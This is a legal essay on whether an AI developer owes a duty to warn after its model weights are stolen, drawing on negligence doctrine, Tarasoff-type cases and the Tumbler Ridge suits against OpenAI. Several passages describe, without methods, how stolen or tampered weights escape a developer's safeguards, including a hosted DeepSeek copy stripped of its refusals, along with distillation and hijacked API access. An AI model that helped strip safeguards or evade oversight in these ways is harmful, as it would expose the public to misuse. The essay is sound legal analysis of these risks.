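# Duties to Warn and an AI Developer's Liability for Silence After Its Model Weights Are Stolen

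## What is taken when model weights are stolen, and who might sue over silence?

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell someone about a danger. American courts impose one on manufacturers who sell hazardous products and, in some states, on psychotherapists whose patients threaten violence. No court appears to have decided whether the duty also binds an AI developer that discovers the theft of a dangerous model and keeps quiet. If it does, people whom criminals harm with the stolen copy could sue the developer as well as the criminals, who are usually anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages.

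*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, defines a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs, such as questions, to outputs, such as answers. The weights are the numbers inside that function. During training, the developer adjusts them over an enormous body of examples until the outputs become useful, and the resulting weights are stored in a set of files. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model, and can change what it does by training it further.

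### What a copy lets a thief do

Customers of the leading AI companies normally have no access to the weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls. The developer can log those requests, screen them with separate software, and close the account of a customer who seems to be breaking into other people's networks. These safeguards are not part of the weights. When a thief runs a stolen copy on private machines, the requests never reach the developer, so it cannot log them, screen them, or cut off the thief's access.

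Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them. Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to openly published models, disclosed in November 2026 that an intruder had replaced a DeepSeek model on its service with an altered copy. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the copy refused almost nothing on safety tests, while its scores on two tests of ability were unchanged. The intruder used weights that were already public, not stolen, but there is no obvious reason why the technique should work less well on stolen weights.

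The developer also cannot get the copy back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may learn of the theft late or never. New passwords will prevent a second theft but will not affect the copy already taken. A court order to delete the files binds only a person the court can find. The developer cannot repair a model on a criminal's server the way a carmaker can recall a defective car or a software company can send out a fix.

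The law of warnings matters after a theft because nearly everything the developer can still do to help strangers involves telling someone something. For example, if the developer uses its own copy of the model to look for software flaws that the thief's copy is likely to find, no one can fix those flaws until it tells the software's makers.

### What is publicly known of actual thefts

Model weights have leaked before. In October 2022, intruders took source code and models from NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, and the files spread online. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers, appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta announced it. Both leaks became public almost immediately, so neither company could keep its leak secret, and both models were weak by 2026 standards.

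As of early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. The nearest reported case concerns Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes Fireworks as saying that a breach in early October reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) also lists model weights among the affected material. The weights were at least exposed and may have been stolen, but they came from partly trained models that belonged to customers. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that Fireworks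 notified every affected customer. One of those customers, the software company Notion, says it learned of possible access to its own customers' data only on 6 November.

The rest of what Fireworks lost was customer data. Theft of customer data is an easier problem because the company knows whose data it held and can usually tell them what to do. For example, an attacker reached the coding-software company Cursor through a key that Fireworks had exposed. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that the company emailed affected customers a list of the credentials to replace. The people a thief might harm with a stolen model are a much larger group, and nobody has a list of them.

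Two other practices are called theft but do not involve stealing weights. In the first, criminals hijack a business's paid access to a model and resell it. Google's investigators, whose findings Greig summarises, saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, but the model stayed on the provider's computers and the abuse ended when the provider cut off access. The second is distillation, which Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes as capturing a model's outputs to train a different model. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned that companies in China were doing this to American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini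 and Grok as targets. Distillation can transfer a good deal of ability, but it produces another company's imitation, and a victim who blamed the original developer would have to explain why selling answers to questions was careless.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI, which is a step short of copying its weights. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* described on 4 December 2026 are more relevant to the risk of theft. They used a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its weights, created by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to American national security work. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the story, reports that both companies stood at or just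 below level 3, enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. However, Anthropic's own August risk report had stated that its safeguards were not meant to stop state attackers with previously unknown software flaws, and that no other frontier developer met that bar either.

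The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A government that stole weights would have good reason to use them quietly, and the developer might be the only other party that knew.

### The four elements of negligence

Tort law lets an injured person sue the wrongdoer for compensation, and its most general form of claim is negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main legal basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models, and that it mostly is already because there is little regulation. A claimant has to prove four things and loses the case if any of them is not proved.

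The claimant must first show that the developer owed a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care for a class of people that includes the claimant. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a general duty of this kind, owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. They think a developer may have to pay for physical harm or property damage that follows from carelessly developing, storing or releasing a model. Unlike storing a model, staying silent after a theft is a failure to act, and courts are much slower to require people to help strangers than to forbid harming them.

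*Breach* is a failure to do what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Judges and juries decide this after the harm has occurred, though they are supposed to ignore hindsight. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat violating a relevant safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, and give considerable weight to a company's disregard of its industry's safety standards.

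The plaintiff must also show *causation*, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is not too remote. Somebody else's crime can break that connection, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend of treating it as broken only when the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. AI companies have warned the public for years that their models could be misused, which makes it awkward for them to call such misuse unforeseeable. But judges interpret foreseeability flexibly, and some have shielded gun makers from liability for predictable shootings. The victim of a computer crime may also never find out that an AI model was involved, let alone which one.

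The last element is *damage*, a kind of loss that negligence law compensates. Bodily injury and property damage qualify, but financial loss without either often does not.

All of this is state law. Each of the fifty states has its own version, so silence that is actionable in one state could be lawful in another.

### A hospital, a supplier and some investors

An invented case will help test these rules. A developer has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. On day 1, an intruder copies its weights. The developer discovers this on day 10 and tells only a federal agency. On day 60, criminals use the copy to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies. The hospital spends $20 million on recovery, and one of its suppliers loses income while orders stop. On day 90, news of the theft leaks, the developer's value drops, and its investors lose money.

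The model in the example need not be much better than existing models. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The patient's family could bring two separate claims against the developer. The *security claim* is that the developer guarded the weights badly, and it concerns what the developer did up to day 1. The widow of a man killed by anthrax in 2001 brought a similar claim against those she held responsible for guarding the germ. The *silence claim* is that the developer knew from day 10 that a dangerous model was in unknown hands and failed to warn. It concerns the fifty days between the discovery and the attack.

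The security claim and the silence claim can succeed or fail independently. Suppose the intruder was a foreign intelligence service that used software flaws nobody else knew about. A jury might well conclude that a reasonable company would not have kept it out, and the security claim would then fail for lack of breach. The developer could still be liable for its silence, because good security does not explain why it said nothing once it knew of the theft. Conversely, a developer with very poor security that warned everyone on day 11 could be liable on the security claim but have a good defense to the silence claim.

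The silence claim gives the family a second way to sue the developer, but it is harder to win than the security claim. The family must show that the developer had a duty to speak, whereas the security claim requires only a duty to take care of a dangerous thing in one's possession. The family must also prove that a warning would have changed events. The hospital might have ignored it, or found no fix for the flaw that the criminals used.

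The security claim also gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own work. This is especially true of a theft, because announcing it on day 10 would give every later victim their first evidence for a suit over bad security. A silence claim would give the developer a reason to disclose, but the strength of that reason depends on how often concealed thefts come to light. In the example, the family can sue over the silence only because somebody leaked the theft on day 90. And if the duty begins only when the developer actually knows of a theft, a company can avoid it by not looking very hard.

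The developer in the example did tell the agency, which might have passed a warning on, done nothing, or classified the theft and forbidden the developer to tell anyone else. Each of the victims would have to argue about whether telling the agency was enough.

Their positions are otherwise quite different. The patient's family has the kind of loss that negligence law treats as most serious, and would sue for wrongful death, as state statutes allow survivors to do. The family would have to claim that the developer's duty extended to people the developer had never heard of. No sensible warning would have gone to the patient, who could have done nothing with it. The family would therefore have to argue that if the developer had warned the hospital or the makers of its software, the computers would probably have stayed on and the patient would probably have lived.

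The hospital could have acted on a warning itself, so its causation argument is more direct. Its difficulty would be claiming the $20 million recovery bill. If the attack destroyed data or equipment, the hospital would argue that this was property damage and that the bill resulted from it. The developer would reply that the bill is a purely financial loss and that the hospital's own neglected software let the criminals in. The family might make the same argument about the software and sue the hospital as well.

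The supplier has the weakest case of the four. It lost sales because a customer could not place orders, but its own people, premises and computers were unharmed. Courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, largely because a single shutdown can cost an almost unlimited number of businesses money. The supplier would have to persuade a court to make an exception.

The investors would ordinarily sue under securities law rather than in negligence. They would claim that the developer had misled them about a fact that a reasonable investor would probably have thought important, either through a false statement or through an omission that made its other statements misleading. They would also have to show that the deception caused their losses. They would not need to mention the hospital, and could bring the same suit even if the thief had never used the model.

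## When does tort law require a warning to strangers?

American tort law does not require people to rescue strangers or warn them of danger, even when doing so would be easy. Someone who comes across a drowning man or a mugging may walk on. The California Supreme Court gave both examples in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) and explained why so harsh a rule has lasted. It said that people should be free to choose whether to help a stranger, without fear of a lawsuit, and that courts would find it hard to decide how much unselfishness the law can demand, or whom to hold liable when fifty people have all failed to help.

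The problem of the fifty bystanders hardly arises after a weight theft, because the developer may be the only party besides the thief that knows. But that alone does not help the patient's family, because even a lone passer-by with a rope has no duty to rescue a drowning man.

Courts have traditionally based the rule on a distinction between *misfeasance*, which is creating or worsening a risk, and *nonfeasance*, which is merely failing to help someone at risk. The developer told the hospital nothing between day 10 and day 60, which looks like nonfeasance. But an omission can be part of conduct that creates a risk, as when a driver fails to brake for a pedestrian at a red light. The judges in *Brown* called the two terms imprecise and preferred to ask, as the Restatement does, whether the defendant's "entire conduct created a risk of harm". A separate opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's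 *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance* also reads the Restatement to mean that once a person's whole course of conduct has created a risk, careless omissions count as much as careless acts. The developer's whole course of conduct includes training and storing the model, as well as keeping quiet afterwards.

A person who did not create a risk may still have a duty to act because of a promise, a statute, or a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, such as a therapist's relationship with a patient. The family's most direct argument relies instead on the rule for people whose own earlier conduct created the danger.

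### When the danger is of one's own making

Section 321 of the Second Restatement (1965) applies when a person does something and later "realizes or should realize" that it has put someone else in unreasonable danger of physical harm. That person must take reasonable care "to prevent the risk from taking effect", even if the original act was blameless. Nora Freeman Engstrom adapts an example from the first Restatement in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship. A man lends his neighbor a car he reasonably believes is sound. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish. If he says nothing and the brakes fail the next morning, he can be liable.

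Under the words "should realize," a developer that ignores obvious signs of a theft could owe the duty before anyone there admits that a theft took place. The words probably do not require it to look for intruders when it has no such signs.

The Third Restatement divides the same ideas among three sections. Under section 37, the no-duty rule covers only people whose conduct has not created a risk of harm. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, although a court may make an exception for a whole class of cases for reasons of principle or policy. Section 39, the successor to section 321, applies when a person's "prior conduct, even though not tortious, creates a continuing risk of physical harm", and the harm must be "of a type characteristic of the conduct". The person must then use reasonable care "to prevent or minimize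 the harm". Because the prior conduct need not be tortious, meaning wrongful in a way that could itself support a lawsuit, section 39 can apply to a developer whose security was excellent.

Section 39 covers only physical harm, so the patient's family could rely on it, but the supplier and the investors could not. The hospital could rely on it only if the attack damaged something it owned.

A duty is also only one element of the claim. Engstrom's Jotwell review gives the example of a driver whose car stalls in traffic. The driver owes other motorists reasonable care, but on some roads a reasonable driver would stay put. A developer could likewise owe a duty and satisfy it with a confidential call to a federal agency.

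### How far courts have adopted the rule

Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025), in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, count thirty-one American jurisdictions that have adopted the rule behind sections 39 and 321. They define adoption generously, counting any jurisdiction where at least one court has applied the rule and none has rejected it. Engstrom, reviewing a draft for Jotwell, reports that courts cite the rule often only in Texas and West Virginia. In every other jurisdiction, fewer than ten cases have relied on it. The researchers also found many cases where the rule would have fit, including some where the lawyers argued about duty at length but never mentioned it. They suspect that judges and lawyers either do not know the rule or think it has no limits.

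Two collisions with animals show how differently courts can treat similar facts. In the Alaska Supreme Court's *Parnell v. Peak Oilfield Service Co* (2007), two vehicles travelling in opposite directions hit a moose at nearly the same moment on an icy highway before dawn. Both drivers left the carcass on the center line. Fifteen or twenty minutes later, another car struck it and overturned, leaving a passenger, Shannon Parnell, quadriplegic. She sued one driver's employer, which argued that its driver had created no hazard because the other vehicle had probably already killed the moose.

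The judges rejected that argument and held that, under section 321, two people can each be treated as having created a hazard if each contributed substantially to it and realized the danger. They reasoned that the duty is meant to get people to act at once, and that a strict causation test would encourage everyone involved to deny responsibility until an investigation had finished. They added that a motorist who merely passes an existing hazard owes no duty.

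The South Dakota Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Zerfas v. AMCO Insurance Company* (2015). David Zerfas swerved around a dead deer on an interstate, crossed into oncoming traffic and died. His widow's insurance claim depended on whether the unknown driver who had hit the deer owed her husband a duty to move it or warn of it. The court held that the driver owed no such duty, and based its decision on foreseeability. It reasoned that motorists have to keep a lookout, that other drivers had avoided the carcass, and that a duty would make anyone who hit a wild animal responsible for the safety of everyone behind.

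*Zerfas* is a bad sign for the family because the judges reached their answer without working through the continuing-risk rule. Their reasons are less damaging because a driver can see a deer in the road and steer around it, whereas a hospital cannot tell that a stranger has copied a model's weights.

The broad duty in section 7 has had a mixed reception too. Iowa adopted the Third Restatement's approach in 2009, but *A Dereliction of Duty?* (Smith 2021) concludes that the state's supreme court has often failed to start from the presumed duty when a party invoked an exception. The Arizona Supreme Court declined to adopt the framework in *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018). Steenson (2023) describes states where a duty depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the specific harm. Steenson also describes a Kentucky appeals judge who warned of catastrophe if the state's supreme court left foreseeability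 to juries.

### From a dangerous model to a duty to warn

Applied to the invented theft, the family's argument runs as follows.

1. By building and storing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, the developer created a risk of physical harm to other people.
2. The theft turned this into a continuing risk, because the copy stays in use and the developer cannot get it back.
3. A warning could have reduced the risk.
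4. The developer therefore owed a duty of reasonable care from the time it realized, or should have realized, what had happened, even if nobody at the company was to blame for the theft.

Showing that the developer created a risk takes more than showing that there would have been no model to steal without it. That fact makes the developer only a cause of the harm. Stapleton (2009) criticized drafts of the Third Restatement for conflating the two. The final text of section 39 avoids this mistake by requiring a characteristic harm. In the Restatement's illustration, a man takes a friend to watch his basketball team, and the friend, distracted by a heavy defeat, falls down the stairs on the way out. The invitation was a cause of the fall, but the host owes no duty under section 39 because falling downstairs is not a characteristic risk of being taken to a game.

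Computer intrusion looks much more characteristic of a model that excels at finding software flaws. If the developer had found this ability in its own tests and guarded the weights because of it, it could hardly call such an attack a freak event. The argument would be much weaker if the model had ordinary abilities, or if anyone could already download an equally capable one, since the theft would then have added little to the danger hospitals already faced.

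It is easier to show that the risk continued after the theft. Like the developer, the man who lent his car had lost control of a dangerous object but still had the knowledge that made a warning useful. However, he knew who was driving the car, while the developer does not know who has its model or whom they will attack. *Parnell* partly addresses this difference, because the drivers who hit the moose could not have known who would come around the bend next.

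Whether a warning could have reduced the risk depends on who would have received it and what they could have done. To establish a duty, the family needs to show only that the developer could have taken some reasonable step, such as telling software makers which kinds of flaw its model finds most easily. Proving that this step would have kept the hospital's computers running is separate and harder.

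### Did the thief create the danger?

The developer will answer that the thief created the danger. The day before the theft, the model was on guarded computers and endangered nobody. The developer committed neither of the two crimes that then put the patient at risk.

*Parnell* partly answers this objection, because two people can create one hazard. But both drivers in that case hit the moose by accident, within moments of each other, and the court stressed how unusual the situation was. It is much easier to treat a burglar who deliberately copies a finished model as the only person who created the resulting hazard.

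The law has long counted other people's foreseeable misconduct among the risks that a person can create. Section 302 of the Second Restatement, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), includes harm that comes about through a third person's foreseeable action. In a footnote to *Brown*, the judges discussed an earlier case in which somebody stole a commercial truck left unsecured in a high-crime area and caused injury with it. They wrote that a car owner is not ordinarily liable just because a thief took the car and hurt someone, but that leaving a vehicle unguarded sometimes increases the risk of harmful misuse. When it does, the owner's duty concerns the owner's own conduct, and the rule about bystanders does not apply.

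If the developer's security was poor, the family can use this reasoning directly to argue that careless storage increased the risk and the developer then did nothing to reduce it. If the security was good, the family has to argue that merely making and keeping the model was enough. The wording of section 39 allows this, but nobody thinks the owner of a properly locked car must warn other motorists after an expert thief drives it away. The family would have to argue that theft and misuse are characteristic risks of a highly capable hacking model but not of an ordinary car. This is a reasonable claim about a model whose value to criminals was obvious and whose developer had special defenses against them. Still, it would extend a rule that most courts rarely use, and many judges would probably reject it.

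The silence claim is therefore weakest in the situation where the family needs it most, when good security has already defeated the security claim.

The thief may also have changed the model. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) thinks a developer has a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable when somebody else has retrained the model and it behaves substantially differently. A thief who removes the model's refusals has changed its behavior a good deal. But the altered DeepSeek copy at Prime Intellect kept its scores on tests of ability after it stopped refusing requests. If the criminals relied on an ability that the developer had trained into the model, the missing refusals should do little to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

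### California's two steps

California's version of these rules matters more than most because several leading AI developers have their headquarters there and its supreme court recently explained in *Brown* how the rules fit together. Three athletes whose taekwondo coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued USA Taekwondo, which registered and disciplined coaches, and the United States Olympic Committee, which oversaw USA Taekwondo. The appeals court let the claim against USA Taekwondo continue because its power over coaches gave it a special relationship with the abuser. The court dismissed the Olympic Committee from the case because it had no such relationship with anyone involved.

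The athletes asked the California Supreme Court to find a duty on policy grounds alone. The court refused and set out a two-step test. A court must first find a source for a duty to protect, such as a special relationship. If it finds one, it then uses the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 case about the duties of landowners, to decide whether to limit or remove the duty. Those factors cannot create a duty, however strongly they favor a warning.

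A defendant's own risky conduct can create the duty at the first step, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.* in July 2023. Robert Kuciemba worked for a construction company that, according to the complaint, breached a San Francisco health order by moving workers who might have been exposed to COVID-19 onto his site. He caught the virus and infected his wife, Corby. The company objected that it had no special relationship with her, but the court said the claim did not require one because it was about the company's own conduct. It also did not matter that the company had not created the virus, since it had allegedly raised her chance of catching it.

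The family of the dead patient would rely on *Kuciemba* for this first step, and the developer would try to distinguish it. The judges contrasted Corby Kuciemba's claim with cases in which the defendant failed to protect someone from a third party's negligent or intentional misconduct. Robert was an innocent carrier, whereas the people who attacked the hospital were criminals. The Kuciembas also alleged that the defendant had breached the health order, but a theft that nobody could have prevented involves no equivalent misconduct by the developer. If a court treated the case as a failure to protect, the family would need a special relationship, and the developer had no dealings with the patient and no control over the thief. Justice Cuéllar, concurring in *Brown*, acknowledged that the line between a bystander and someone who creates a risk can be subtle and hard to apply.

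Suppose the family gets past this point. It then faces the *Rowland* factors, and on those the Kuciembas lost.

| *Rowland* factor | Infection carried home, in *Kuciemba* | Silence about stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability of harm | For a duty: health orders had alerted employers to the risk | For a duty, if tests had revealed what the model could do |
| Certainty of injury | Little at issue, because illness and death are tangible | The same for a patient's death |
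| Closeness of conduct to injury | Slightly for a duty | Weaker, because criminals chose to attack |
| Moral blame | For a duty: employers knew more and had more control | For a duty: the developer knew and the victims could not |
| Preventing future harm | Mixed, or slightly against | Mostly for a duty, though it may discourage looking for thefts |
| Burden and wider consequences | Decisively against | The main dispute |
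| Insurance | Too little information | Unclear |

### A duty to everyone

The court refused to recognize a duty, even though the harm to Corby Kuciemba was foreseeable, because too many people could sue or be sued. Every employer in California could become a defendant, and there would be millions of possible plaintiffs even if the duty covered only people who lived with an employee. The court quoted a federal court in Wisconsin, which had said of the pool of plaintiffs that "it's an ocean". It also expected the claims to be hard to prove and hard to dismiss early, because a plaintiff might have caught the virus elsewhere. Courts applying Maryland, Wisconsin and Illinois law had refused similar claims.

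A model that criminals can use against any computer in the world also threatens a vast number of people. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or bad for society. Choi expects that some courts might accept that a developer owes no duty to distant victims it could not foresee when it released a model, while others would decide the question under proximate causation. Like the Kuciembas, victims would have trouble proving what caused their harm, since an attacker might have used a model other than the stolen one, or none.

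One of the family's answers is that only a few companies make the most capable models, so a duty confined to them would not turn every business into a defendant. The judges in *Kuciemba* made this point about *Kesner*, an earlier case in which they had allowed claims by people who became ill from asbestos on a relative's work clothes. They noted that asbestos cases involved a limited group of companies and a rare cancer. Stolen weights would also involve few defendants, but the number of people at risk would be similar to the number at risk from COVID-19, the disease at issue in *Kuciemba*.

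The number of people at risk also may not be the right thing to count. A driver endangers everyone on the road and owes all of them reasonable care, which courts can manage because each crash injures only a few. COVID-19, by contrast, infected millions. If thieves use a stolen model for a handful of attacks, there will be few lawsuits, however many people they could have targeted, but thousands of attacks would make the comparison with COVID-19 much closer. A court would have to guess which is more likely, because California judges apply the *Rowland* factors to a whole category of cases rather than to the one in front of them.

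The burden of complying with the duty also differs. An employer could follow every precaution and still have infected workers, so the California Supreme Court feared that liability would push essential businesses into excessive caution or closure. A developer that learns of a theft can fulfill its duty by deciding whom to warn and warning them. *Kesner* treated the burden of complying with a duty as the most relevant one, and the court refused to protect defendants merely because they had injured so many people that compensation would be expensive. Without such a principle, the argument for requiring a developer to warn anyone would oddly become weaker as the number of people its stolen model could hurt increased.

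*Kuciemba* nevertheless shows that California judges will sometimes accept that result, so a family that wanted to avoid it would be wise to propose a limit. In *Kesner* the court confined the duty to members of the worker's household. A court in a stolen-weights case could confine it to organizations that a sensible warning would have reached, such as software makers and hospitals. The duty would then cover a hospital but not its patients. The court could extend the duty to people who depend on those organizations for their physical safety, but almost everyone depends on a hospital at some time, so the duty would cover nearly as many people as it would without the limit.

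## Does the therapist's duty to warn, from Tarasoff, reach an AI developer?

If a court decides that the thief alone created the danger, the patient's family will have to base the developer's duty on a special relationship instead. The most famous one in American tort law is between a psychotherapist and a dangerous patient. Courts have relied on it to hold therapists liable to people they never met, and the family wants the same result against the developer. Victims of a mass shooting in Canada are now trying to hold an AI company to a similar duty.

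### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff on 27 October 1969. Her parents alleged that two months earlier he had told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, that he intended to kill her. The hospital's staff concluded that Poddar needed confinement and told the campus police, orally and in writing. The police detained him briefly, found him rational, and let him go once he promised to stay away from Tatiana, but nobody warned her or her parents.

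In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that therapists who determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. The therapists had no connection with the victim, Tatiana Tarasoff, but their relationship with their patient, Prosenjit Poddar, was enough to create the duty. The duty is to protect, not just to warn, so what a therapist must do depends on the circumstances.

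The parents also sued the campus police, who had known of the threat and had even held Poddar in custody. The court found that the police owed Tatiana no duty because they had no special relationship with either her or him. Knowing about the danger did not by itself create a duty, and the family can prove little about the developer beyond its knowledge. The therapists had reported Poddar to the police, and that did not defeat the claim against them, so telling only a federal agency might not protect a developer.

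Most states now have some version of the rule. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that recognize no such duty. California wrote the duty into a statute in 1985 and amended it in 2013. A therapist there can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

These statutes may make the duty harder to extend. Lior counts only ten states that base the duty on case law. In the other states that recognize it, the family would be asking judges to apply to a software company a duty that legislators wrote for therapists, and a judge could reply that the legislators left everyone else out.

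### When nobody knows who the victim will be

Poddar threatened one particular woman. Four years after *Tarasoff*, the same court considered a threat against a whole neighborhood.

The Supreme Court of California's *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) concerned James, a juvenile offender whom the county held under a court order. According to the complaint, the county knew that he was dangerous to young children and had said he would kill one in his neighborhood if released, though he did not say which one. The county sent him home to his mother on temporary leave without warning her, the police or local parents. Within a day he murdered Jonathan Thompson, a boy who lived nearby.

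The *Thompson* court held that the county had no duty to warn. A California appeals court explained in *Koepke v. Loo* (1993) that the judges had worried about damage to parole and probation programs, and that the only sign of danger had been "nonspecific threats of harm directed at nonspecific victims" (excerpted in Alexi's *Does a court have a duty to warn the public*). The *Thompson* majority also doubted that a general announcement would make parents much more careful than they already were.

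Justice Tobriner, who had written *Tarasoff*, dissented in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. He argued that the county's custody of James gave it a special relationship with him, and therefore a duty to control him and to warn. Federal Judge Rothstein later concurred in *Anthia Vu and Hung T. Vu v. The Singer Company*, following *Thompson* because it was binding but calling its view of foreseeability "myopic".

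*Thompson* is a serious obstacle for the family. The county knew who was dangerous and had legal control over him, but the developer has no control over the thief and may not know the thief's name. A public announcement that someone has stolen a model would also be the kind of general warning that the majority thought useless.

In Thompson v. County of Alameda, the court found no duty to warn a neighborhood about a released juvenile offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child. That result fits stolen weights better than the court's reasons do. The court worried that warnings would harm the offender's rehabilitation, which is not a concern with a stolen model. It also thought warnings would do little good, because parents already tell their children to avoid strangers and can do little more on hearing that a dangerous teenager is somewhere in the area. But a software maker that learns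 what kind of flaw to look for can find it and fix it.

Washington State gives unnamed victims more protection. Jan DeMeerleer had been a patient of the psychiatrist Howard Ashby for about nine years and had sometimes spoken of suicide and of killing people. He never named his former girlfriend, Rebecca Schiering, or her children as targets. In July 2010 he killed her and one of her sons, and then himself. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that a mental health professional's duty extends to anyone the patient foreseeably endangers, even if the patient has named nobody. It left a jury to decide whether Schiering and her children were foreseeable victims.

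If a Washington court applied that test to stolen weights, hospitals could reasonably argue that they were foreseeable targets, since criminals attack them often. But *Volk* expanded the group of people who can sue a therapist without extending the duty to new kinds of defendants. The duty still depended on Ashby's long relationship with his patient.

### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

The most important attempt to apply a duty of this kind to an AI company followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. The category was "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI closed the account. Its staff considered telling the police but decided against it. Lior reports OpenAI's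 explanation that the messages did not meet its threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Later that month, OpenAI said it would have referred her messages to the police under its revised policy, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the banned account. The apology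 and the new policy suggest a report was feasible, but they do not establish that the law required one.

*Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes the first suit, which Cia Edmonds filed in March in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Her daughter, Maya Gebala, survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck. In April, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California, alleging that the defendants had negligently failed to notify the police and had aided and abetted the shooting. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more suits.

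British Columbia also sued OpenAI, Moon reported on 22 September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Earlier that month, the province's premier, David Eby, had accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

In the September complaints, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the messages a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations had played any part. No court has tested either account. A similar allegation could arise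 in a case about a concealed theft.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada because the witnesses and much of the evidence about causation are beyond the reach of a California court (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). By 18 September the company had filed dozens of motions making this argument. In one of them, it described the questions at stake as "significant issues of British Columbia law and public policy" (quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

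OpenAI has also attacked the claims directly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that relays a TechCrunch story of 7 December, reports that OpenAI denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI thus disputes both the relationship and the identifiability of the victims. It added that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help the company deny that its product encouraged her, but the plaintiffs could also cite them to show how many signs of danger its systems had recorded.

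OpenAI has taken a similar position on an earlier shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025. It argued in a Florida federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

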